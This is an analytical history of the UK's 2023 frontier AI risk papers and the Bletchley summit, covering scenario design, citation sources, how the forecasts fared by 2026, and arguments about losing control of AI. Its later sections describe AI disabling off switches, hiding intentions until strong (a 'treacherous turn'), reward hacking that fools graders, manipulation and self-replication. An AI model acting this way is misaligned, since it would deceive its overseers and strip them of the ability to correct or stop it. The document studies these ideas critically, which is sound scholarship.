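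The Office for Science built its five scenarios for 2030 from five uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and whether countries would cooperate. It set two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The Office later published a score from 1 to 5 for each scenario on each uncertainty.

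| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Safety | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers combine systems into autonomous agents, and accidents and attacks follow | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Large companies' specialized systems automate many jobs, and the public turns against them | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems lead to more fraud and crime than authorities can handle | 3 | 2 | 2 |
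| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A large company launches a system that it calls AGI and that nobody can fully test | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| AI disappoints | Progress slows and investors move on to other technologies | 1 | 4 | 3 |

All five scenarios are rather bleak because the Office excluded new government policies and mostly benign futures so that officials could test their own ideas against difficult conditions. The scenarios therefore provide very little evidence about how likely a bad outcome is. Only the fourth deals directly with existential risk. In it, some researchers fear that the system could improve its own code and set off the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence.

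In a separate, fuller passage, the Office wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if misaligned or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts thought this very improbable and saw few plausible ways for it to happen. To pose such a threat, a model would need control over something like weapons or financial systems, and would then have to defeat every attempt to stop it.

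This cautious wording commits the government to very little. It describes the evidence without giving a probability, and no one could rule out most speculative dangers. The UK government also defined existential risk as human extinction or "societal collapse". This is wider than Bostrom and Ord's definition, which excludes a collapse from which society later recovers.

According to the annex's summary, many experts consider an existential threat "highly unlikely". The annex ends with the same scale of probability words as Annex B, on which that phrase means a 10–20% chance. That would be an alarming estimate of the risk of extinction or collapse, and delegates who took the scale literally would have read it as a warning. The experts almost certainly meant something lower, as the main text refers to a "very low likelihood".

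The Office described three routes to catastrophe. In the first, a system that can act in the world and improve itself pursues its goal in a harmful way and avoids correction. In the second, one company's model comes to run many vital systems, which then fail together. In the third, people gradually hand over so much to AI that they can't do without it, even though they don't understand it. For these routes the Office cited a survey of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, a paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, and a post on the forum LessWrong. It did not cite Bostrom or Ord here. It cited a paper co-written by FHI's Stuart Armstrong a little later, when discussing how to keep the ability to switch a system off.

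In Annex A, the Government Office for Science promised a fuller report on the scenarios "shortly". The Office dated that report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), to January 2024, but the government published it only on 28 April 2025, as Annex C. It added the scores, more detail on the method and the results of a small public consultation. Participants thought safety more important than capability, and found AI's risks much easier to imagine than its opportunities. The Office admitted that it had worked quickly to be ready for the summit and might have missed some evidence.

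### Where the main paper's sources came from

The last 32 of the 279 notes belong to the chapter on loss of control. The other 247 cite about 280 different works, which the table sorts by origin. Each work counts once, however often officials cited it, and is listed under its first author's main employer at the time or under the organization or outlet that published it. As an exception that favors the centers, a work that came out of a center's research counts as the center's even if its author worked mainly elsewhere. The figures are approximate because some authors had two employers and a few had none.

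| Origin | Works (approximate) | Share | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, CSER and GovAI | 11 | 4% | Racing between developers, expert surveys, access to models |
| Other safety nonprofits and their funders | 20 | 7% | Trends in computing power and data, forecasts |
| AI companies | 75 | 27% | Abilities of models, training methods |
| Other academics | 100 | 36% | Reliability, bias, jobs, misuse |
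| Official bodies | 17 | 6% | Competition, cybercrime, misinformation |
| Press | 32 | 11% | Recent incidents, statements by company heads |
| Banks, consultancies, security firms, other think tanks and individuals | 25 | 9% | Investment, malware, business use |

Officials used the centers' eleven works to support these claims:

- **Racing.** A developer that commits to strict safety standards on its own may fall behind its rivals. Officials cited *Racing to the precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and an overview of AI governance by Allan Dafoe.
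- **Faster AI research.** AI systems that automate AI research could speed up progress. One source was Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, an FHI report better known for arguing that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services instead of a single agent.
- **Timing.** In some surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave human-level AI a more than 10% chance by 2035. Two of the three surveys cited were by researchers at FHI and GovAI.
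- **Values.** Even if researchers could make AI follow people's goals, people would still disagree about which goals. Dafoe and colleagues had written on cooperation between AI systems, and Korinek and a colleague on whose goals AI should serve.
- **Access.** Developers can let people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them a copy. Toby Shevlane had described this approach as "structured access".
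- **Economic power.** AI may be a general-purpose technology like electricity, and a few companies may dominate it. Officials cited Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe for the first point, and a paper by Korinek and Jai Vipra for both.
- **Public information.** Competition for attention leads people who produce information to sacrifice accuracy. This came from a 2020 report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at CSER and elsewhere.

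*Racing to the precipice* is the cited paper closest to the centers' main concern. In its mathematical model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. The danger grows with the number of teams and their hostility to each other. It can also grow when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks. The government used only the paper's general conclusion. In the same note, it quoted OpenAI's charter, in which the company worries about a race without time for safety precautions.

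Most of the centers' works likewise share a note with sources from elsewhere that support the same claim. Only Shevlane's paper and the report by Seger and colleagues are each cited alone for a claim, and neither claim is about extinction. Officials could have deleted all eleven works with very little rewriting.

The paper's argument depends more on the twenty or so works from other safety nonprofits and their funders. Eight came from Epoch, a research group that collects data on AI training and received money from Open Philanthropy. Officials used Epoch's figures for the growth in computing power, the cost of training and the supply of data, so much of their case for expecting rapid progress relied on its work. Open Philanthropy's own staff wrote several others, including Holden Karnofsky's summary of forecasts about human-level AI and Tom Davidson's argument that AI could greatly accelerate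 its own development. Effective altruism's funders and researchers therefore contributed more to this paper than the Oxford and Cambridge centers did, mostly data and forecasts.

Officials also cited five works that had not yet been published. These were a Nuclear Threat Initiative report on AI and the life sciences, an Epoch analysis of language models, a paper by Davidson and two colleagues on improving a model cheaply after training, a study of computer security at AI companies by Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, and a guide by Korinek to using AI in economics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative report appears in six notes and supports much of the section on biological weapons. Officials usually hear about unpublished work from somebody involved, so these five citations are better evidence of personal contact than most of the others. Four point to contact with people working on AI safety or security.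 Only Korinek's guide has a link to a center, and it is not about risk.

The count has several limits. It sorts people by employer, and people in this field often changed employers. Jan Leike's papers count as company research, although he had earlier spent time at FHI. Shevlane had moved to Google DeepMind by 2023, so the paper he led there on testing models for extreme risks also counts as company research, even though GovAI and CSER researchers helped write it. A source for a central argument counts the same as a newspaper story about a faked kidnapping. Officials may have added some references after making up their minds, or because a reviewer suggested them. Ideas that everyone in the field already shared may have needed no reference.

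The notes also don't show why officials gave loss of control its own chapter alongside misuse and societal harms. That decision mattered more than any single reference, and the centers could have influenced it through conversation or by making the subject familiar over twenty years. But the drafters read widely and relied mainly on universities and on the companies whose products they were describing, and the count of references rules out the idea that the government simply restated the centers' literature.

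### How the forecasts had held up by 2026

Officials most underestimated progress in autonomous agents, systems that carry out a long series of steps toward a goal without human help. In 2023 the best-known example was AutoGPT, a program that made GPT-4 plan a task and then prompt itself through it. The UK government wrote that such agents struggled with most tasks and "often get stuck in loops". In Annex A, the Office for Science expected better agents to need substantial research. In its least dramatic scenario, semi-autonomous agents were in use by 2030, but only in organizations that had overcome practical obstacles.

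The Government Office for Science revised its scenarios in June 2026 in *AI Scenarios 2030*. The paper cites measurements by METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, which rates software tasks by how long they take a person and finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The Office warned that these were well-defined programming tasks and that half the attempts failed. Even so, AI had overtaken the 2023 scenario of disappointing progress four years early. In its replacement, "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028, but AI still writes nearly all computer code by 2030.

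The main 2023 paper has proved more accurate on this point than Annex A. In the main paper, officials wrote that advanced agents might arrive in the "not too distant future", and they reported both the companies' confidence and other researchers' doubts. In Annex A's most dramatic scenario, open-source developers made the breakthrough in the late 2020s. Capable agents came earlier, and the large companies built the leading ones.

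Annex B forecast that generative AI was "unlikely", meaning a 25–35% chance, to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. In 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work. People still chose targets and made some decisions, so the forecast held, but not by much. Annex B also described AI's ability to find security flaws and avoid detection as much less mature than its ability to write convincing phishing messages. By 2026 the Government Office for Science described AI systems as more capable than experts in some areas, and it listed AI-enabled cyberattacks among the dangers that could do significant harm even without dramatic further progress.

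Annex B called it "highly unlikely" that open models would be more capable than the leading commercial models by 2025. The commercial models did stay ahead, but only by a small margin. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and relatively cheap open model in January 2025, and the Office estimated in 2026 that open models matched the best closed ones after about three months. A dangerous ability that only a few companies control may therefore be available to everyone a few months later, which leaves governments little time to prepare.

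The UK government was also right that AI development was unlikely to slow before 2025. Overall, its short-range security forecasts were accurate but gave little indication of how soon some of the outcomes would occur. The longer-range scenarios underestimated how fast AI would improve, although some critics in 2023 had thought them too speculative.

In 2023 the Office had said only that nobody could rule out an existential threat from AI. In 2026 one of its main findings was that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Its sixteen outside advisers again included people from the centers' network, among them Sam Manning of GovAI, Hamish Hobbs of CLTR and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was by then at another Cambridge institute. The others included researchers from Google DeepMind, IBM and several universities. The Office said it revised the scenarios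 because AI's abilities, investment in it and world politics had all changed profoundly since 2023.

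## The idea of losing control of AI, from Turing to 2022

The idea of losing control of AI was more than seventy years old when British officials gave it its own chapter in October 2023. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or correct AI systems, and writers have described two main ways it could happen. In an active takeover, AI systems work to reduce human control, for instance by stopping people from switching them off. In a gradual handover, people give AI more and more decisions until they can't take them back, even if no system ever disobeys an order. A test that checks whether a model disables its off switch would therefore miss a gradual handover.

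### Turing, Wiener and Good

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins its timeline of the idea with the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would eventually rule the world and recommended destroying all of them. Alan Turing knew Butler's work and applied the idea to computers. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion program, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control".

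Turing didn't explain how or why the machines would do so. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of his remarks from 1951, in which he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even then we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a fuller account of how control could fail. It described checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen. People can stop a machine only if they know it is doing something wrong, and a fast machine may finish before they find out. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because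 he can't sense his body's position.

Wiener also worried about the instructions people give to machines. If a bottle factory's program aims only at maximum production, the owner may go bankrupt from unsold stock before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener thought armies might use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and that the machines would have to learn from war games. If the scoring in the games didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

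The bottle factory and the war machine do exactly what they are programmed to do. Wiener came closer to the idea of a takeover when he compared machines to slaves. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park, added the idea of runaway improvement. In a 1965 paper he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat,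 in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote this line often leave out the condition. Good still wanted people to build the machine soon, because he thought human survival depended on it.

He later became less hopeful. In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good explained how a machine could get around its off switch without force. It could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and select older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people had to watch the machines' "motivation". In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat got from Good's longtime assistant, Good suspected that the word "survival" in his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

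All of this predates the centers, and Good died in 2009, three years before CSER opened. Neither he nor Wiener explained why a machine with an ordinary purpose would try to stop its operators from switching it off.

### Instrumental convergence

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short conference talk by Omohundro, illustrates these tendencies with a robot that chooses whatever actions lead to the most chess. The robot will act to stay on, because it cannot play chess while it is off. It also has reason to take resources and copy itself onto other computers. It has reason to protect its goal too, because a future version that preferred checkers would play less chess.

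Omohundro based part of this argument on a theorem from economics. Suppose a man prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He could drive in circles forever, paying for each trip and never ending up better off by his own standards. As Omohundro explained the theorem, an agent can rule out such losses only by acting as if it were maximizing expected utility. This means giving every outcome a numerical value, weighting each value by the outcome's probability, and choosing the action with the highest total. Omohundro expected that an AI able to rewrite itself would remove its own inconsistencies and come to resemble this ideal.

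Bostrom's 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* included a chapter on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He worked at the Singularity Institute in California, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he had found no major works on the subject to cite. He warned readers against imagining AI as a kind of person, since two AI designs might have less in common than a human has with a petunia. He preferred to think of an AI as an "optimization process" that steers the world toward some target. He compared predicting its behavior to riding with a friend who is driving you to the airport in a strange city, when you know where you will end up even though you can't predict the turns.

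Yudkowsky also criticized a careless argument for the danger, that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity and therefore would. This skips the question of motive. He called it the giant cheesecake fallacy, because a superintelligence could also bake cheesecakes the size of cities. The Singularity Institute later answered the question of motive by arguing that the danger came from competition for scarce resources, not from malice.

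Bostrom organized these ideas into a compact argument. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, which he wrote at FHI, set out the first two of the following premises, and *Superintelligence* made them famous two years later. In outline, the argument runs:

1. **Goals are independent of intelligence.** In principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so the thesis is compatible with the view that a truly wise being would be kind.
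2. **Many goals share the same intermediate aims.** This is instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's final goal, it will usually do better if it stays in operation, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and gains resources.
3. **A capable system would therefore resist correction.** If people switch it off, it can no longer work toward its goal. If they change the goal, its future self will work toward something else. Both make its present goal less likely to succeed.

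In the book, Bostrom added that a system might hide its intentions for a while. A weak system that expects people to punish disobedience has good reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to stop. He called this change a "treacherous turn". Because of this possibility, good behavior during testing can't prove that a system is safe.

One of Bostrom's examples was a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, but which could still have reasons to disable its off switch, hide its plans and take over other people's computers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine expects to reach a trillion digits if nobody interferes, but thinks there is a 1% chance that its operators will switch it off after a billion. If it leaves the switch alone, it loses on average 1% of the remaining 999 billion digits, or about 10 billion. It therefore does better to disable the switch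 if it would lose fewer than 10 billion digits on average by trying, including the risk of getting caught. If people would certainly catch it now, it does better to wait. It also has a reason to take over other people's computers, since more computers mean more digits.

A more modest goal may not solve the problem. Bostrom imagined a system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it still can't be completely certain that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, so it could keep acquiring resources to check again, unless checking requires giving up something it ranks higher.

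He listed several exceptions. A system might change its goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or extra knowledge might not be worth the effort of getting it. Powerful rivals could make it pointless to grab resources. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the system feels. Filing a tax return helps people with many different goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

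Bostrom credited Omohundro with two pioneering papers on instrumental convergence and borrowed an illustration from Yudkowsky. The central argument had come from outside the university, mostly from California. FHI's contribution was to name the theses, state them carefully and bring them to a wide audience.

### The objection that AI systems don't pursue goals

Critics have mostly accepted the first premise, or at least its simplest part. Caplan (2016), an economist replying to a list of Yudkowsky's premises, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the thesis too full of jargon to judge. Bostrom's version is also easy to accept because it concerns only which minds are possible, not how likely engineers are to build a dangerous one.

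More critics have objected to the assumption that AI systems pursue goals at all. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project in Utrecht, called the argument misguided and objected to Omohundro's treatment of existing AI as "goal seeking". Also in 2018, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made a more technical criticism of the appeal to expected utility. He argued that any behavior maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximizes a function that gives the highest value to twitching. The theorem therefore can't show that an intelligent system will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, or that it will resist being switched off. Eric Drexler's FHI report on AI services raised a similar doubt, since none of the services would need a long-term goal of its own.

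Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, replied to his critics that the chess robot's logic was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to understand. But Shah and Drexler questioned whether AI systems would have goals like the robot's at all. A better reply is that companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems with goals, because customers will pay more for an assistant that can plan, get around obstacles and finish a long job. Companies have since built such agents. This reply makes the danger depend on what engineers build rather than on a law about all intelligent machines.

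Engineers might also be able to build a machine that has a goal but accepts correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley studied a robot designed to help its user but unsure what the user wants. Suppose its plan is equally likely to gain the user 3 points or set him back 1. If the robot disables its off switch and goes ahead, the user gains 1 point on average. If it lets him stop a bad plan, he gains 1.5 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain about what the user wants, and weakens if the user often makes mistakes. Bostrom's third premise is therefore strongest for a system with a fixed goal and great confidence in it.

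### Giving control away

The idea of a gradual handover is also older than the centers. In a 1966 passage included in Muehlhauser's timeline, the writer Maxwell Cade predicted that countries would build superhuman machines to help them govern. Leaders would have to either restrict the information a machine received, which would make its advice worse, or in effect surrender control of the country to its judgment. Countries that surrendered control would dominate those that refused. In Cade's account, political leaders give up power to keep pace with their rivals, so the machines don't need to seize it.

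Paul Christiano wrote the best-known modern version, *What failure looks like* (2019), while he was at OpenAI. He argued that machine learning is better at reaching targets people can measure than at doing what they want. Reported crimes are easier to measure than safety, and the value of a portfolio is easier to measure than real control over anything. As AI takes on more of the work of companies and governments, the measured results could keep improving while people understand less and less of what is happening. Some would object, but the AI they would need to investigate and persuade others would have the same flaw. Christiano expected society to lose the ability to steer its future slowly, with no single moment of defeat.

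In the second half of the post, Christiano returned to active takeover. Training might accidentally produce systems that seek influence, since performing well in training would help them gain it. These systems could behave well for years while people came to depend on them. A war or natural disaster might then cause many of them to fail at once, leaving people unable to regain control. The gradual handover described in the first half would leave people much less able to stop such a takeover.

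In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, described how people could lose control to AI without being deceived by it. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful systems instead of one. In his main story, companies automate their management because automated firms are faster and cheaper. These firms increasingly trade with one another, in deals too complex for people to follow. Boards and regulators can see that production is rising, but can't tell whether it benefits people. The firms eventually use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as clean water and breathable air. Critch argued that technical work on making each system obey its owner wouldn't be enough, since competition could drive the economy in a direction that no owner chose. He and David Krueger, the CSER affiliate who later helped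 plan the Taskforce's research, had made a similar case for studying groups of people and machines in a 2020 report.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objected to Christiano's story in 2019. He was also a research associate at FHI (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*), so the centers' network included prominent skeptics. Hanson saw the story as an extreme case of the principal–agent problem, in which someone hires an expert whose work they can't fully check. Patients manage to use doctors, and shareholders executives, despite this problem. Economists have not found that it becomes disastrous when the agent is much more intelligent than the principal.

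Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that economists had rarely studied such a case. Their models usually assume that the principal understands the situation well enough to design a sensible contract, which Christiano doubted. The reply weakens Hanson's objection but gives no evidence for a catastrophe. Patients can also rely on courts, medical boards and other doctors, while people in Christiano's story might have nobody equally capable to turn to.

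A more practical objection is that people would notice polluted air and stop the companies that caused it. Critch answered that by then the automated companies would be too well defended, and too necessary for basic needs, to shut down. Even so, his story requires governments to miss or ignore the problem for years. Governments have often been slow to regulate profitable industries, but they do regulate them, and the handover argument is weaker than the takeover argument at explaining why they would never catch up.

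### Versions for machine learning

Modern AI developers train a system on many examples and adjust it whenever it does badly. They don't write down a goal for it to pursue literally, as Bostrom's examples can suggest. Ben Garfinkel, then at FHI and later the head of GovAI, argued in 2020 that the classic arguments relied too much on abstract thought experiments about imaginary systems. He pointed out that developers shape a system's abilities and goals in the same process, and that they would often notice and correct bad behavior before the system became powerful. His criticism is important partly because he worked at the institute that had made those arguments famous.

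Researchers replied with experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco, Krueger and colleagues published the best-known example in 2022. They trained an AI agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it often passed the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They had rewarded it for getting the coin, but it had learned to go right, which produced the same behavior in training.

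A team at DeepMind that included Rohin Shah, who had moved there from Berkeley, reported further cases the same year. In one, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the team replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner and kept losing points.

These experiments partly answer Garfinkel by showing that developers can shape abilities and goals together and still produce a capable agent with a bad goal. But the agents were small, and none of them deceived anyone or protected itself from correction. The CoinRun agent also improved when the researchers placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels. Developers can fix a mistake like this once they have thought of it, but it is unclear how many they will fail to anticipate when a system acts in the real world instead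 of a game.

Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Lawrence Chan of Berkeley and Sören Mindermann of Oxford built a longer argument on this research in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They began with reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted. A more capable model might know that it is in training and which mistakes its human graders are likely to miss, and could therefore learn to produce work that only looks good. It might also learn broad goals that persist outside training. Finally, for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom had given, many of these goals would give the model reason to gain power and avoid correction. They supported the first two steps with results from existing systems, but had to rely much more on theory for the last. No one had yet seen a model go through all three steps, and if the argument is right, a capable model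 would try to hide it.

Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy tried to quantify the danger in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he drafted in 2021 and posted more widely in 2022. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He then estimated the probability of each of six claims, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

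| Carlsmith's claim | Probability if the earlier claims are true | Probability of all claims so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than ones that are attractive to use but would seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
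| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. An advantage of his method is that skeptics must say which claim they think is wrong. For example, someone who thinks companies will refuse to use unsafe systems can lower the fourth number without disputing that such systems are possible.

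But small disagreements can change the total a lot. If the third and fifth numbers rise from 40% to 70%, it triples to about 16%. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that multiplying a long chain of probabilities usually gives too low an answer, because people forget how much the truth of the early claims should change their view of the later ones. Other critics thought Carlsmith was much too pessimistic. When Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own estimates, the answers ranged from less than one in a million to more than 75%.

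## Loss of control as a risk category at the Bletchley summit

On 4 September 2023 the UK government announced its objectives for the Bletchley summit without mentioning loss of control. It promised to focus on the "potentially dangerous capabilities" of the most powerful AI systems, and its only example was the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity. Three weeks later it published an introduction to the summit that named misuse and loss of control as the two kinds of risk to concentrate on. Turing had described the fear of losing control to radio listeners in 1951, and it was now one of the main subjects of a meeting between 28 countries and the European Union.

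### Who wrote the summit's scope

People close to Sunak had raised the subject before September. In June, Matt Clifford warned that without global regulation people could struggle to control "very powerful" systems, The Irish Times reported. Clifford and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, later became the prime minister's two representatives for the summit.

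On 22 September, Dowden (2023) publicly put loss of control on the summit's agenda in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*. He said the main risks of frontier AI would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives", and he wanted the summit to look at biosecurity, cyberattacks and "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves". In reply to anyone who thought this was science fiction, he quoted the May statement on extinction and called it an "expert consensus". That was an exaggeration, and a month later the government's own papers described experts as divided.

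The UK government published its introduction three days after the speech. Officials had reduced Dowden's three sources of risk to two. "Misadventure", which presumably meant accidents, no longer had a heading, although the document defined AI safety as preventing both deliberate and accidental harms. The document described loss of control as risks from "advanced systems that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". This barely defines the category, because it describes what people want from the systems but not what happens when they don't get it. Delegates couldn't have told from it whether the category covered a machine that resists being switched off, a government that depends on AI it doesn't understand, or both.

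One reason the UK government gave for choosing only two risks was that existing bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were better places to deal with misinformation, bias and mass automation. It said the summit should complement their work rather than repeat it. Loss of control therefore qualified partly because no other international forum had taken it up.

The document has no named author. The most likely drafters are civil servants at DSIT working with Clifford, Black and Nitarshan Rajkumar, the technology secretary's adviser. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative credits Rajkumar with having "co-created" the summit. Clifford told MPs on 8 November that he had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier, so he was there for both September announcements. Rajkumar had been there longer and had already co-written a paper on the harms of increasingly autonomous systems.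 No public evidence shows which of them proposed the category, or whether someone at one of the centers suggested it.

No earlier draft of the scope is public, so the announcement of 4 September is the only earlier version available for comparison. The government's page lists three changes after publication, to a question-and-answer session, a summary of consultations and the list of attendees. A PDF copy of the government document has the two categories in the same words.

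Clifford came closest to explaining the category's origins in *Matt Clifford*, a ChinaTalk interview after the summit. Researchers he met in Beijing before the summit had talked to him about AI systems that could copy themselves and about biological and chemical weapons. He said their list of risks was extremely similar to one in an effective altruism forum post, and that the British and Chinese sides had started from "a very similar framework". He added that he didn't know enough of the history to say how much of the resemblance was causal. He compared only the Chinese list to the forum post, but if the British framework was very similar, it must have resembled the post too.

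### The chapter's argument and its sources

In its October 2023 paper, the UK government explained what it meant by loss of control. The term covered both a gradual handover of control to AI systems and a takeover, in which the systems "actively seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The government noted that a gradual handover would make a takeover easier.

| Step in the argument | Notes | Main support |
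|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree about the risk | 248–249 | A skeptical article; warnings by Hinton and Bengio; the extinction statement |
| Organizations already rely on AI that does harm | 250–253 | Research and press reports on recommendation and medical algorithms |
| Competition and misplaced trust increase that reliance | 254–259 | Economics, a user survey, psychology |
| Society drifts in a direction nobody chose | 260–262 | Christiano and Critch |
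| A bad actor tells a system to reduce human control | 263–266 | Bengio's testimony to the US Senate; Britain's counterterrorism strategy |
| Training produces goals that nobody intended | 267–268 | Ngo and colleagues; experiments on goal misgeneralization |
| Many such goals are easier to reach with less human control | 269 | Chapter 7 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| Systems may act on their goals consistently | 270 | Ngo and colleagues; Carlsmith |
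| Researchers differ on whether this is guesswork or the default outcome | 271–272 | The same skeptical article; Russell |
| Systems show early signs of the necessary abilities | 273–279 | Studies of manipulation; a test by ARC Evals |

The handover argument begins with AI already in use. Officials called medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients "misaligned", which stretches the word. One of their sources is an article on how IBM's Watson system fell short of its promises in health care, but a product that works poorly is a different problem from a system that pursues the wrong goal. Still, at this point they needed only the modest claim that organizations keep using flawed systems that are cheaper or more effective than people. Users also trust AI too much. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 43% of people who used generative AI believed its answers were always factually correct.

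Officials then claimed that AI could steer society against its own long-term interests even if no developer wanted this. They supported the claim with Christiano's *What failure looks like* and Critch's post on multipolar failure. Both are careful essays, but they contain scenarios and no data. Christiano had also reviewed the government's paper. Officials compared the problem to climate change to explain why people might see it and still fail to stop it.

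According to officials, a takeover would require a system with both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed when people tried to stop it. A person could supply the disposition, for instance by giving a system the goal of preserving itself. Officials had in mind terrorists and people who regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor. In those cases a takeover would begin as misuse, so the summit's two categories overlap more than the scope document suggests.

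The disposition could also arise by accident, and the chapter's account of how depends heavily on one idea from FHI. Experiments such as CoinRun had shown that trained systems can pursue unintended goals, but an agent that runs to the wrong end of a video game has no reason to resist its operators. To explain why a wrong goal would lead to resistance, officials needed instrumental convergence, and their only source for that step was Bostrom's chapter. They could have deleted the centers' works from the rest of the paper with little rewriting, but here they would have had to cite Omohundro instead or rely only on Ngo and Carlsmith, who used the same idea.

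Officials listed three early signs of capability:

- **Manipulation.** A companion chatbot based on GPT-3 had quickly won its users' trust, and one user claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships". In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a model that had been set to favor one opinion, and afterward their own views moved toward it. Larger models were also better at lying in simple games.
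- **Cyber offense.** AI already made some attacks easier for people to carry out. A system that could find and exploit security flaws on its own might gain money, computing power or access to infrastructure.
- **Autonomous replication.** No system could yet copy itself, survive and adapt on the internet without help. ARC Evals had found that AI agents could do some of the necessary tasks.

None of this research found a system trying to gain power. It covered only the means such a system might use, and some of it was weak evidence even of those. For example, officials counted models' tendency to agree with users as a possible basis for manipulation, but a model may do this because people gave higher ratings to answers they agreed with. Officials wrote that the abilities of 2023 models were not enough to pose a significant risk. They repeated Annex A's point that a catastrophe would also require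 control of systems such as military or financial ones, and they called the danger "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

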